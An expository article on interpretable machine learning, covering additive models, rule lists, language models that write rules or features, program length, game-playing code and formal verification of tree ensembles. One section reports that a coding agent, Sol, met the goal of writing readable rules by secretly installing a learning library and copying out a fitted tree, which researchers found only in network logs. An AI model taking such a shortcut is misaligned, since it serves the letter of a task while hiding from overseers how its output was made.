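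Recidivism and credit fit this description. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance and on where the police patrol, and whether someone repays a loan depends on future illness and job loss. Kumar and colleagues ran ten older learning algorithms on 1,200 cases from the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended. Six of the ten, including single trees and small ensembles, had error rates between 32.4% and 33.3%. On HELOC, a dataset about repaying home-equity credit, eight of the ten had error rates between 28.4% and 31.6%.

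The argument doesn't guarantee a small model for every task. If the outcome follows a complicated rule with little noise, good models may be so rare that no simple one is among them.

### What the benchmarks rank

Black boxes score highest on current benchmarks. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 small and medium-sized datasets, chosen from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs. For years, boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, usually did best on tabular data. In TabArena, newer neural networks did as well or better, and so did tabular foundation models on small datasets.

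A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of other tables. To make a prediction, it takes in the training table along with the new row. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the second version of one such model, TabPFN, was trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets. On real datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it needed 2.8 seconds to beat ensembles tuned for four hours. Its successor TabPFN-3.5 averaged 4.3 seconds per round of fitting and testing in trials by the consultancy AIMultiple.

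The size of the dataset affects which black box performs best. AIMultiple found that foundation models were most successful when data was limited, while XGBoost was the only consistent winner on large tables of numbers. AIMultiple is a weaker source than TabArena, and it measures how often a model comes first, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

TabArena's leaderboard has a similar limitation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, explains that it uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A rating difference between models A and B translates into a chance of A winning:

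$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 10 in 11 comparisons between them, but the lead doesn't show whether it wins by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten. TabArena also found that models perform best when researchers combine several differently tuned versions of the same model, so the strongest entries are even less readable than a single black box.

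These rankings are good evidence that someone who cares only about accuracy should start with a black box. A hospital deciding whether to give up a readable model has to compare error rates to see how much more accurate the black box is.

### Curves instead of rules

Among readable models, the closest rivals to black boxes are usually additive models rather than trees or rule lists. An additive model with pairwise terms has the form

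$$F(x) = b + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each *g*ⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each *h*ⱼₖ is a surface showing the joint effect of two features. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see where the risk starts to rise.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They trained seven additive models and seven common alternatives on the same 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs in total to tune them. Five of the alternatives were black boxes, including XGBoost and random forests, and the other two were linear models and single decision trees. The additive models were competitive with the black boxes, and Kruschel and colleagues concluded that accuracy and readability don't strictly trade off on tabular data. This conclusion is based on the additive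 models, so it doesn't extend to a decision tree with ten leaves.

Larger comparisons have found broadly similar results. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets against about 30 other methods, including leading boosted ensembles. The model ranked in the top third. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled results from 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, but their advantage had narrowed over time.

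Additive models may also lose less accuracy on unfamiliar cases. For 40 datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a block of similar cases from the training data and tested the models on it. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM (*p* = 0.006). A smooth curve follows the surrounding trend across a gap in the training data, whereas trees give cases in the gap much the same prediction as those at its edge. The researchers searched for blocks that made prediction especially hard, so the advantage may be smaller under the changes in data that usually occur.

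But pairwise terms quickly make an additive model long. Twenty features give 20 curves and up to 190 surfaces, and 50 features give up to 1,225 surfaces. Some methods keep only the most useful pairs, but Dimitriadis and colleagues include a term for every pair. Versions without pairs did worse.

A readable curve can also mislead people about the world. Additive models with similar accuracy on the COMPAS data show very different effects for the same features, and one of them suggests that there is no racial bias. They can differ this much because the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit about equally well, is large, which is also what makes small models possible. Reading one model shows what that model does, but not whether the others have the same pattern.

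### What a small tree or rule list gives up

The error rates that Kumar and colleagues report show the cost of more compact forms. Each learner here had 1,200 training examples. CORELS produces a single rule list, TAO a single tree, and the last method adds up 15 trees with one test each:

| Task | Always give the commoner answer | CORELS | TAO tree | 15 one-test trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 24.1% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 15.8% |
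| Subscribing to a bank's offer | 11.7% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 45.1% | 34.8% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Repaying credit (HELOC) | 47.8% | 31.6% | 30.6% | 28.9% |
| Stroke | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Leaving a phone company | 26.5% | 22.5% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| Water safe to drink | 39.0% | 38.3% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Average | 28.4% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 21.7% |

On average, the rule list makes 1.3 more mistakes per hundred cases than the ensemble, and the tree makes 0.6 more. On HELOC the rule list makes 2.7 more, so a lender using it on 10,000 applicants would make about 270 extra mistakes. With only 250 training examples, the rule list averaged 0.9 more mistakes per hundred than the ensemble and the tree averaged 2.6 more, so additional data narrowed the tree's gap but widened the rule list's.

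The comparison probably understates what an optimal rule list can do, because Kumar and colleagues stopped CORELS after 10,000 search steps, allowed at most two conditions per rule and cut each numeric column into four ranges. It also understates the gap to a strong black box, because they didn't test XGBoost or TabPFN.

In three of the seven tasks, none of these learners did much better than always giving the more common answer. A model that always predicts no stroke is easy to read and wrong only 4.9% of the time, but it is useless to a doctor. Small models can look as good as large ones on such data because finding the few people at risk barely lowers the error rate. For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena measures how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above those without it, which is a fairer test when the outcome is rare.

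Small trees are at a greater disadvantage when predicting a number than when answering yes or no. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods on 137 number-prediction tasks and 79 yes-or-no tasks, with trees limited to six levels. On the yes-or-no tasks, a boosted additive model was slightly ahead, and most of the other methods had overlapping results. On the number-prediction tasks, the differences were considerable, and additive models and short formulas did better than trees. A tree with eight leaves can predict only eight different house prices, but eight leaves may be plenty for deciding whether a price is above a threshold.

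### A language model that writes one rule at a time

In autumn 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a language model could find better rules than a conventional search. They first ran 12 readable learners on eight datasets from the collection that Kruschel and colleagues had used: the seven in the table and one about which students go to college. The strongest was SLIPPER, a 1999 algorithm that builds a set of voting rules. Their own learner, CLIPPER, keeps SLIPPER's procedure but has a language model write the rules:

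1. The program draws 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the language model.
2. The model writes one rule as a short Python function.
3. The program tests the rule on the full training set and calculates its vote.
4. If the rule separates the two classes well enough, the program keeps it. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the default score.
5. The program changes the weights of the examples, and the next round begins.

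The last step directs the language model towards cases that the existing rules get wrong. If *D*ₜ(*i*) is the weight of example *i* in round *t*, the new weight is proportional to

$$D_t(i)\,\exp[-y_i\,\alpha_t\,r_t(x_i)]$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a high earner and −1 for anyone else, αₜ is the rule's vote, and *r*ₜ is 1 if the rule applies. The marriage-and-degree rule from the start had a vote of 1.04, so it multiplies the weight of each high earner it covers by 0.35 and the weight of each other person it covers by 2.8. These groups had 14.1% and 1.6% of the total weight before the change. Their weights are now in a ratio of about 5.0 to 4.5, which is close enough to equal that a second copy of the rule would get almost no vote.

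Kumar and colleagues gave each learner the same training sets, drew ten for each size, and tested on a quarter of the data that they had set aside. When SLIPPER was also limited to 100 examples per round, CLIPPER made fewer errors at all nine training sizes. The fairer practical comparison lets SLIPPER search all the data and gives CLIPPER hints, which are the best single condition for each column according to SLIPPER's own search. These are the average error rates on the seven larger datasets:

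| Learner | 100 examples | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER | 26.2% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| Language model writing all the rules at once | 25.4% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.2% |

CLIPPER with hints beat CORELS and several other rule learners at every size tested, but its advantage over SLIPPER was about one point with little data and disappeared by 2,000 examples. CLIPPER's loop mattered more than the choice of language model. Swapping between six models changed the error by at most 1.5 points. Asking a model for the whole classifier at once, with a tool for checking drafts, raised the error by about 2.4 points at 1,200 examples compared with CLIPPER using the same tool.

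The language model seems to help mainly by using the meaning of the column names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with codes such as "a01", CLIPPER's average error on the eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Some of this advantage could come from memory, since these are old public datasets that the model may have seen. But CLIPPER also had the lowest error on research abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended, at 6.9% compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. Its largest gains were on text. On five tasks such as spotting spam, its error averaged 14.8% with 750 examples, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, which could only check which words were present.

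CLIPPER's classifiers were usually small, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules across its versions and training sizes. Kumar and colleagues consider this well within the range people can inspect. They cite the factory interviews by Heider and colleagues, though those recorded opinions and didn't test reading. The 74-rule classifier mentioned earlier came from the version that could also query the training data while using hints, which had a median of 10.5 rules and a mean of 17.4 at 2,000 examples. Because a classifier can be much larger than the median, anyone who needs a readable one has to set a size limit in advance.

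### An agent that copied out a decision tree

When Kumar and colleagues gave the entire task to general-purpose coding agents, they asked for a short series of if-then rules and banned imported libraries and learned weights from the finished classifier. They intended the agents to write rules by studying the examples, but didn't forbid other methods, so the agent Sol could take the shortcut described earlier. It installed a machine-learning library and, in one run, copied out a fitted decision tree.

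In the 10 runs where Sol took the shortcut of installing the library, its error averaged 1.4 points lower than the best other system's on the same data. In its other 14 runs, it averaged 1.0 point higher. Kumar and colleagues then repeated all 24 runs with an explicit ban on using or writing a learning algorithm. Sol's average error on the seven larger datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, and it lost most of its advantage over CLIPPER.

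The researchers discovered the shortcut from network logs of when an agent downloaded software, not from the rules. A reader could still tell from the rules what the finished classifier would do with an applicant, however Sol had produced them. But the text alone doesn't show why a threshold is 72 rather than 75. A language model may have chosen it from general knowledge of credit, or a fitting algorithm may have chosen it because it suited 250 particular borrowers. A threshold fitted to those borrowers needs more checking on new data than one based on general knowledge.

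### Trees and clinical rules from language models

*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an ordinary statistical algorithm to build decision trees when only a few labelled examples are available. The language model is given the names and types of the columns but none of the data. It proposes single conditions, such as "age 20 or over", with a confidence score for each. The algorithm then arranges these conditions into a tree, starting with the highest-confidence group and choosing the condition that best separates the examples. Qiu and colleagues divided the work this way because language models were better at writing separate conditions than whole paths through a tree.

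In tests on 11 datasets, Qiu and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods in this setting. But the trees are harder to audit because, after the algorithm builds a tree, the language model reviews each path and can replace the answer at the leaf if it is confident enough. A leaf's answer may therefore contradict the examples that reached it, and the printed tree doesn't show which answers the model changed. For datasets with many columns, they also offer a version that combines the votes of several trees, so there is no longer a single readable tree.

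*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write clinical prediction rules in Python. The model receives a statistical summary of the patient data and suggestions based on medical knowledge, writes a first program, and then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The final program is either a branching set of rules or a scoring system. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy on hospital and biobank data was comparable to that of the best existing methods, with the clearest advantages when there were few patients or the condition was rare.

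Their system also keeps every valid version of the program. When a hospital starts recording a new measurement or changes how it defines a disease, the language model revises the old rules instead of starting again. If the edits stay small, a doctor who has already checked one version can compare it with the next and focus on the changed lines and any older rules they affect.

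## Do perception and open-ended tasks have short programs?

The fields of a loan application already have meanings, so a rule can use them directly. A photograph reaches a computer as thousands of brightness values, and a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what the photograph shows. No known program of readable size recognises everyday objects in photographs, or holds a conversation, as well as a neural network does, and we don't know whether such programs exist.

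### Most functions have no short program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : p(x) = f(x)\ \text{for every input } x\,\}$$

It is the smallest description length of any program for *f*. As before, changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant.

Counting shows that few functions have short programs. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs. A function answers yes or no to each input, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one function. So fewer than one function in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, has a program that short. Almost all functions need a program nearly as long as a table of the 1,024 answers.

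A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 yes-or-no values, so a table listing the answer for every possible image would have about 10²³⁶ entries. Most functions of such images need programs about that long, and the observable universe has far too few atoms to store one.

The same count applies to neural networks, so it doesn't establish whether real tasks have short programs. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million weights, which take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each. That is a tiny fraction of 10²³⁶, yet the network can learn to recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly. Which digit an image shows is far from a random function of its pixels. For example, digits consist of strokes, and moving a digit by one pixel rarely changes what it is.

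The combined size of a trained network's weights and the code that runs them is only an upper limit on the complexity of the function it computes, because a much shorter program might do the same job. No general method can determine whether such a program exists. If such a method existed, a short program could use it to search for the first function with a complexity above a million bits and then compute that function. The short program would then describe the function in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

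A reader may also learn little from the shortest program. Some chess networks learn entirely by playing against themselves. A program that contains the rules of chess and the training procedure, and repeats every random choice, would regenerate such a network exactly, perhaps in a few thousand lines. Someone who read it would learn how the network was trained but almost nothing about how it judges a position. An even shorter program, the exhaustive search mentioned earlier, would play perfect chess, but no computer could finish running it. Kolmogorov complexity measures only length, but a program that people can inspect must also run in reasonable time and have parts they can understand.

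### Recovering a primality test from examples

For some tasks, language models can already find a short program from examples alone. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, start from a standard result about why short programs need little data. Suppose the correct rule can be written in *L* characters from an alphabet Σ. A search tries every program, shortest first, and returns the first one that fits all *m* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most

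$$\frac{L\log|\Sigma| + \log(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

For a rule of 200 characters from a 128-character alphabet, 100,000 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. Finding the rule is the hard part, because even ten characters allow about 10²¹ programs. Singhal and colleagues avoid this search by having a language model propose a few likely programs and choosing the one that does best on held-out examples.

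In one task, the model received 100-digit numbers labelled as prime or not. The non-primes all ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit didn't distinguish them from primes. In a recorded run, GPT-5-Thinking tried simple rules about digits, then remainders after division, and finally wrote a Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check for primes using remainders of large powers. With 200 examples, the method produced a program that classified all 10,000 test numbers correctly. XGBoost classified 61.8% correctly, and small language models trained on the same examples reached at most 60%.

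The Miller–Rabin test fits on one screen, and a patient reader can trace it, though understanding why it works takes some number theory. The test was almost certainly in the model's training data, so producing it was closer to recalling a known program than to inventing one. When Singhal and colleagues labelled each number n by whether n + 47 was prime, the correct program became only a few characters longer, but accuracy fell to 80.6%.

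Another task used labels derived from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to scramble its input thoroughly. SHA-256 has a short public program, but every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A short program can exist even when nobody can recover it from examples, so failed searches are weak evidence that a task has no short program.

### Games that fit in a few pages

The programs in *Learning Beyond Gradients* show how far plain code can go in video games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Weng's coding agent, Codex, revised its Breakout program after watching recordings of its failures, and trained no neural network. These were the main steps:

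| Score | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 387 | Predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there |
| 507 | Shifted its aim if it had scored nothing for a long time |
| 839 | Aimed only slightly ahead of a fast, low ball, so that the paddle didn't overshoot |
| 864 | Late in the game, reduced the shift as the ball came close and allowed for a delay in the paddle's movement |

At 387 points, the program could return the ball indefinitely, but the ball had settled into a loop that missed the remaining bricks. Shifting its aim broke the loop. The final score of 864 is the highest possible. A person can understand each change from a one-sentence description and check it against the code.

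At first, the program read the positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory. Codex later replaced this with code that found them on the screen by colour, and the program again scored 864. Perception in Breakout is easy because the objects' colours and simple shapes don't change. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for perception by giving its program the position, size and speed of every object. Its best Breakout program had 125 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 24, and scored 353, compared with 302 and 443 for two standard neural-network methods.

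Results across many games are less even. Weng ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games, making three attempts per game from screen images and three from the game's memory. The median score from images was 0.81 after nearly ten million steps of play, on a scale where 1 matches a human player. Two versions of PPO, a common way of training networks to play games, had medians of about 0.88 and 0.92 after a similar amount of play. The programs needed less play to become fairly good, but PPO was much stronger in several games, including *RoadRunner* and *StarGunner*.

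In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to plan a long route past traps to collect keys. One program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves that it had found by search. The sequence is short and easy to read, but it isn't a general method for playing the game and would probably fail if anything in the room started in a different place. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can plan, remember and recover from mistakes, which ordinary if-then rules handle badly.

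Code can also compete when the difficulty comes from the opponent. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python strategies for repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker. On a score that combines average winnings with resistance to exploitation, the best versions got 122 in rock-paper-scissors and 45 in poker, while strategies from neural networks got −532 and −45. The poker programs explicitly calculated how strong a hand was. The player sees only a few symbols in both games, and Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with much larger inputs.

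### A thousand features for one chessboard

Poesia and Sampaio tried to use readable code for chess, images and text, where people normally use neural networks. Their LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations) models are the decision trees mentioned earlier, which test features that a language model writes in Python.

Besides the leaf-by-leaf algorithm described earlier, they tested one called F2, which works on the whole task at once:

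1. The language model writes ten features.
2. The program trains a random forest on all the features so far and measures how much the forest relies on each one.
3. The model sees some of the features with their scores and writes ten more.

F2 rescores every feature in each round. If it scored each one only by how much the feature improved the previous forest, the earliest features would keep the highest scores simply because they had little competition.

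Both algorithms stop at 1,000 features or fewer. The largest chess model has 50,000 lines, or roughly 50 per feature. The early feature that adds up the pieces takes 6 lines. A later one takes 51 lines to measure how close each side's pawns are to promotion, giving more weight to pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

The chess models estimated White's chance of winning, and Poesia and Sampaio compared the estimates with those of Stockfish, the strongest public chess engine. They also used the models to choose moves and checked how often these matched Stockfish's first choice. "Tree-guided" in the table means the algorithm that writes features for particular leaves:

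| Predictor | Training positions | Typical error in winning chance | Matches Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | – | 11.4% |
| Forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 24.8 points | 14.5% |
| Tree-guided, features by GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | 15.6 points | 17.2% |
| Tree-guided, features by GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | 16.0 points | 33.5% |
| Neural network | 50 million | 16.1 points | 30.3% |
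| Same network design, trained by other researchers | 500 million | – | 58.5% |

The written features helped the forests a lot, letting them match a neural network that had seen 250 times as many positions. Beyond 200,000 positions, more data barely helped the forests, while the network kept improving. A related network trained on 15 billion examples matched 63.5% of Stockfish's moves and played at grandmaster level. A good average estimate doesn't guarantee good play, since the models with the lowest error chose poor moves.

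On images, the features helped much less. MNIST contains small pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains equally small pictures of clothes:

| Predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| F2, features by GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| F2, features by GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| Tree-guided, features by GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |
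| Tree-guided, features by GPT-5-mini | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 98.8% | 90.9% |

Only one of the four LeaPR models beat a forest that worked directly on the pixels, and on clothes it won by just 0.2 points. The language models were at a disadvantage because they wrote the features from the class names, without any pictures. Some of the features are still sensible, such as one that counts the loose ends of pen strokes, which a 5 has and an 8 doesn't. Both datasets are easy by current standards, so the results don't show how well the method would work on ordinary photographs.

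### Readable features in an unreadable forest

A person can read any one LeaPR feature, and most come with a one-line description. The final model is much harder to follow because it is a random forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep. One prediction can involve up to 25,000 tests, besides the feature code. A reader who spent over six weeks on the 50,000 lines of feature code would still not know how the forest combined the features.

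Poesia and Sampaio interpreted their models with SHAP rather than by reading the trees. SHAP explains each prediction of a trained model by giving every feature a positive or negative share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. It also works on neural networks.

The method gave useful clues because the features had meanings. In a set of bird photographs, one model recognised every land bird shown on a land background but only 84% of those shown over water. For one of its mistakes, two of the three most influential features measured vegetation, which suggests that the model was relying on the background. A model for separating human from AI-written text scored 98.8, against 99.0 for a specialised neural detector. One of its most important features was the share of quotation marks that were curly, so it relied partly on typography, which might not help with texts from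 another source.

Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes also applies here, because the SHAP shares describe the forest's behaviour from outside and omit how one feature's effect depends on the others. LeaPR models are nearly decomposable, since most of their features have clear meanings, but nobody could simulate one by hand.

### What happened to Stockfish's written knowledge

Chess programmers have tried readable features on a much larger scale. For more than a decade, Stockfish evaluated positions with a function that people wrote and tuned by hand. The function added up terms for material, king safety, pawn structure and much else, many of them similar to the features in LeaPR's chess models. In 2020, the developers added a small neural network that evaluated positions better, and by early 2024 they had removed the hand-written function.

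Stockfish still searches through possible moves with ordinary code, and the network replaced only the code that judged positions. The network judged them better than the readable code did, even though many skilled people had worked on that code and could test every change in thousands of games. This is good evidence that a weighted sum of human chess concepts leaves out something that matters. It is weaker evidence that no readable function could do as well, because the developers wanted the strongest engine and had no reason to give up strength for readability.

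### Photographs without a network

In May 2026, Weng could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, with pure Python and no neural network. Agents have become much stronger since then, and two papers from November 2026 test parts of this claim on other images.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, asked four coding agents to write programs that outline organs, blood vessels or tumours in medical images. They measured how well the outlined area *A* overlapped with the correct area *B*:

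$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

A perfect outline scores 1. In some runs, the agents could use only classical methods, without neural networks. In others, they could also train networks from scratch on an ordinary processor. For comparison, the researchers trained nnU-Net, a specialised neural-network system, on a graphics processor:

| Images | Best programs without networks | Best programs with networks allowed | nnU-Net |
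|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks with flat images | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Four tasks with 3D scans | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

The programs without networks did better than Weng's doubt might suggest. On ultrasound images of fetal hearts, one scored 0.749, beating nnU-Net's 0.719. But on images of masses inside the heart, the best scored 0.483 to nnU-Net's 0.804. In the 3D tasks, the agents' own networks did worse than classical programs, probably because the agents had too little time to train them without a graphics processor.

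Cao and colleagues don't report how long the programs are or whether anyone could follow them. Classical methods can include large tree ensembles, so a program without a neural network isn't necessarily readable. Outlining a known organ in a standard type of scan is also a narrower problem than distinguishing a thousand kinds of object.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which language models chose the weights of small networks directly, without training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 classified 21% to 28% of pictures correctly from raw pixels, compared with 10% for guessing. The same designs reached 49% to 71% after ordinary training on 45,000 labelled pictures. Claude could not analyse the pictures with code, so the experiment understates what an agent with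 normal tools could achieve. Ok and Lee attribute the low scores to language models being unable to work out what a weight on a single pixel should mean.

The result was very different when the input had meaningful parts. Ok and Lee used DINOv2, a large network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled pictures, to sort patches of each photograph into 256 types. Claude looked at five example pictures for each type, named the objects in them and wrote a table of scores linking the types to the ten categories. The table has only 2,570 numbers, and it classified 96.1% of the photographs correctly. Training on the same patch types with just 100 labelled pictures gave 95.8%, so most of the accuracy comes from DINOv2.

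### Stored detail or missing concepts

These gaps may exist because perception and open-ended tasks need a great deal of stored detail. Answering factual questions almost certainly does, since no general principle would let a short program work out the capital of Australia. Ok and Lee's tests on school science questions fit this explanation. Claude wrote 4,288 facts as plain sentences, and a fixed procedure looked for the fact that best linked the question to one of four answers. The procedure got 50.8% of the questions right, and 54.4% after later revisions. A small pretrained language model with further training on such questions got 82.1%. On a broader exam, the fact tables did little better than guessing.

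Writing an answer was harder than choosing one. For the writing task, Claude wrote a table that could only return answers already stored in it. The table scored 19 out of 100 for how well its words matched the correct answer, while nine pretrained language models with 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters scored 31 to 63.

A model can store a lot of detail and still be easy to inspect. When Ok and Lee removed one line from the text behind a fact table, fewer than one of the table's 3,530 test answers changed on average. A reader can check such facts separately and correct a wrong one with little risk to the rest. In terms of Weng's coupling complexity, the table is long but has few connections between its parts. The forests in LeaPR models are harder to inspect because each prediction combines many features.

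The other explanation is that short programs exist but nobody has found the right concepts to write them with. The DINOv2 experiment supports part of this, because a small table was enough once the input came in useful units. LeaPR models also had little chance to build up concepts, since each feature starts from the raw input and can't use other features. People, by contrast, describe a face by its eyes and mouth rather than its pixels. Poesia and Sampaio expect that harder tasks will need features built from other features. Using a better language model to write the programs also helps, as switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini almost doubled the share of Stockfish's moves that the tree-guided chess model found.

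But DINOv2 needs tens of millions of weights to produce its 256 patch types. The experiment shows that the last step of recognising a photograph can be short, but the earlier steps may still need all those weights. Researchers also spent decades designing image features by hand before neural networks outperformed those features around 2012. This history makes a readable solution seem less likely but doesn't rule one out, because coding agents can now try far more features than those researchers could.

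A direct test would track how long a program has to be to reach a fixed accuracy on photographs as the agents writing it improve. If that length fell steadily, the better explanation for long programs would be that earlier agents lacked the right concepts. If it stayed at tens of thousands of lines or more, the task would probably need that much detail. The evidence so far favours the view that general knowledge and the early steps of vision need stored detail, while short programs are possible once something else has identified the objects.

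Weng recommends using small networks for a robot's perception and code for its rules and safety limits. People could then read the rule that stops the robot when someone is in its path, but they would have to test the network to find out how often it fails to detect someone.

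## What can be proved about trees and rules too large to read?

Suppose again that one leaf of a million-leaf decision tree recommends a fatal dose. An auditor who reads 10,000 random paths will almost certainly miss it, but a short program can check every leaf in seconds and list each dose above a limit the auditor sets. This works because the tree has a finite number of leaves, and each leaf recommends the same dose for every patient who reaches it.

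The tests on the path to a leaf restrict each feature to a range, such as ages 30 to 40. These ranges form a box with one dimension per feature. A rule that compares features with fixed values also describes a box. A computer can therefore answer many questions about all possible inputs by checking which boxes overlap, without trying the inputs one by one.

### Conflicts and gaps in a thousand rules

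Two rules can match the same case only if their ranges overlap in every column. Whether an overlap is an error depends on the rules' answers and on how the rule set breaks ties. A gap is a region where no rule matches.

In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016) look for overlapping rules and cases no rule covers in the decision tables that businesses use. Their algorithm moves through the values in the first column, stopping wherever a rule's range starts or ends and listing the rules that apply there. It then repeats this in the next column with only those rules. Any rules still listed together after the last column overlap, and a similar procedure finds the cases no rule covers. In their small example, two rules match loans of 500 to 1,000 for people with incomes of 500 to 1,000, and no rule matches someone with an income of 200 who wants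 to borrow 2,000.

For a larger test, they grew decision trees on 235,629 real loans, turned each path into a rule and altered a tenth of the rules to create errors:

| Rules | Columns | Time to find overlaps | Time to find gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 3 | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 1,506 | 5 | 5.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 1,496 | 7 | 30.7 s | 18.3 s |

The 1,496 rules form more than 1.1 million pairs. A person who compared one pair every ten seconds would need over four months without a break to check them all. Gaps become harder to find as columns are added, and deciding whether a gap exists is NP-complete when the number of columns is unlimited.

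Calvanese and colleagues also define a masked rule, which never decides a case because a single higher-priority rule matches everything it matches. A masked rule looks like any other. Their definition doesn't include rules that are covered only by several higher-priority rules together, but a solver can check for those as well.

### Two trees solved by hand

In an ensemble, no single leaf determines the answer. Suppose a lender adds the outputs of two trees and approves anyone who scores above 0, with all amounts in thousands:

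```
Tree A                          Tree B
Debt under 20?                  Income under 50?
  yes: income under 50?           yes: +1
         yes: -2                  no:  -2
         no:  +3
  no:  +1
```

The lender wants to know whether a higher income can ever lower the score. If *F*(*i*, *d*) is the score for income *i* and debt *d*, a solver looks for a counterexample:

$$\exists\, i < i',\ d:\quad F(i', d) < F(i, d)$$

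If the solver finds one, the lender can see exactly where the model misbehaves. If it proves that none exists, a higher income never lowers anyone's score. Tree A has three leaves and tree B has two, so there are six combinations:

| Tree A | Tree B | Who reaches both leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1 | Debt under 20, income under 50 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 | Nobody | – |
| +3 | +1 | Nobody | – |
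| +3 | −2 | Debt under 20, income 50 or more | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | Debt 20 or more, income under 50 | +2 |
| +1 | −2 | Debt 20 or more, income 50 or more | −1 |

Two combinations are impossible because nobody's income is both below 50 and at least 50. For people with debts under 20, reaching an income of 50 raises the score from −1 to 1. For people with larger debts, it lowers the score from 2 to −1. The lender would therefore approve someone with a debt of 30 and an income of 45, but refuse the same person with an income of 55.

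Neither tree is enough to show this, because tree A never penalises a higher income and tree B always does. Small differences between thresholds also matter. If tree B split at 48 instead of 50, people with small debts and incomes from 48 to 50 would fall in the second row and score −4. A reader could easily overlook such a narrow band.

Krishna Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested an ensemble of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves that predicted where earthquakes would make the ground slide sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, but a solver found a site where it did within a second.

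Kumar then retrained the model with constraints on three of its four features. One forces the risk to rise or stay level as shaking increases. The solver compared the whole ensemble at two levels of shaking, and took 480 seconds to prove that this constraint had worked. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total and also proves it, because a sum can't fall if none of its parts do. But this faster check can't prove every true claim. In the lender's model, for example, the score of people with small debts rises with income even though tree B's output falls.

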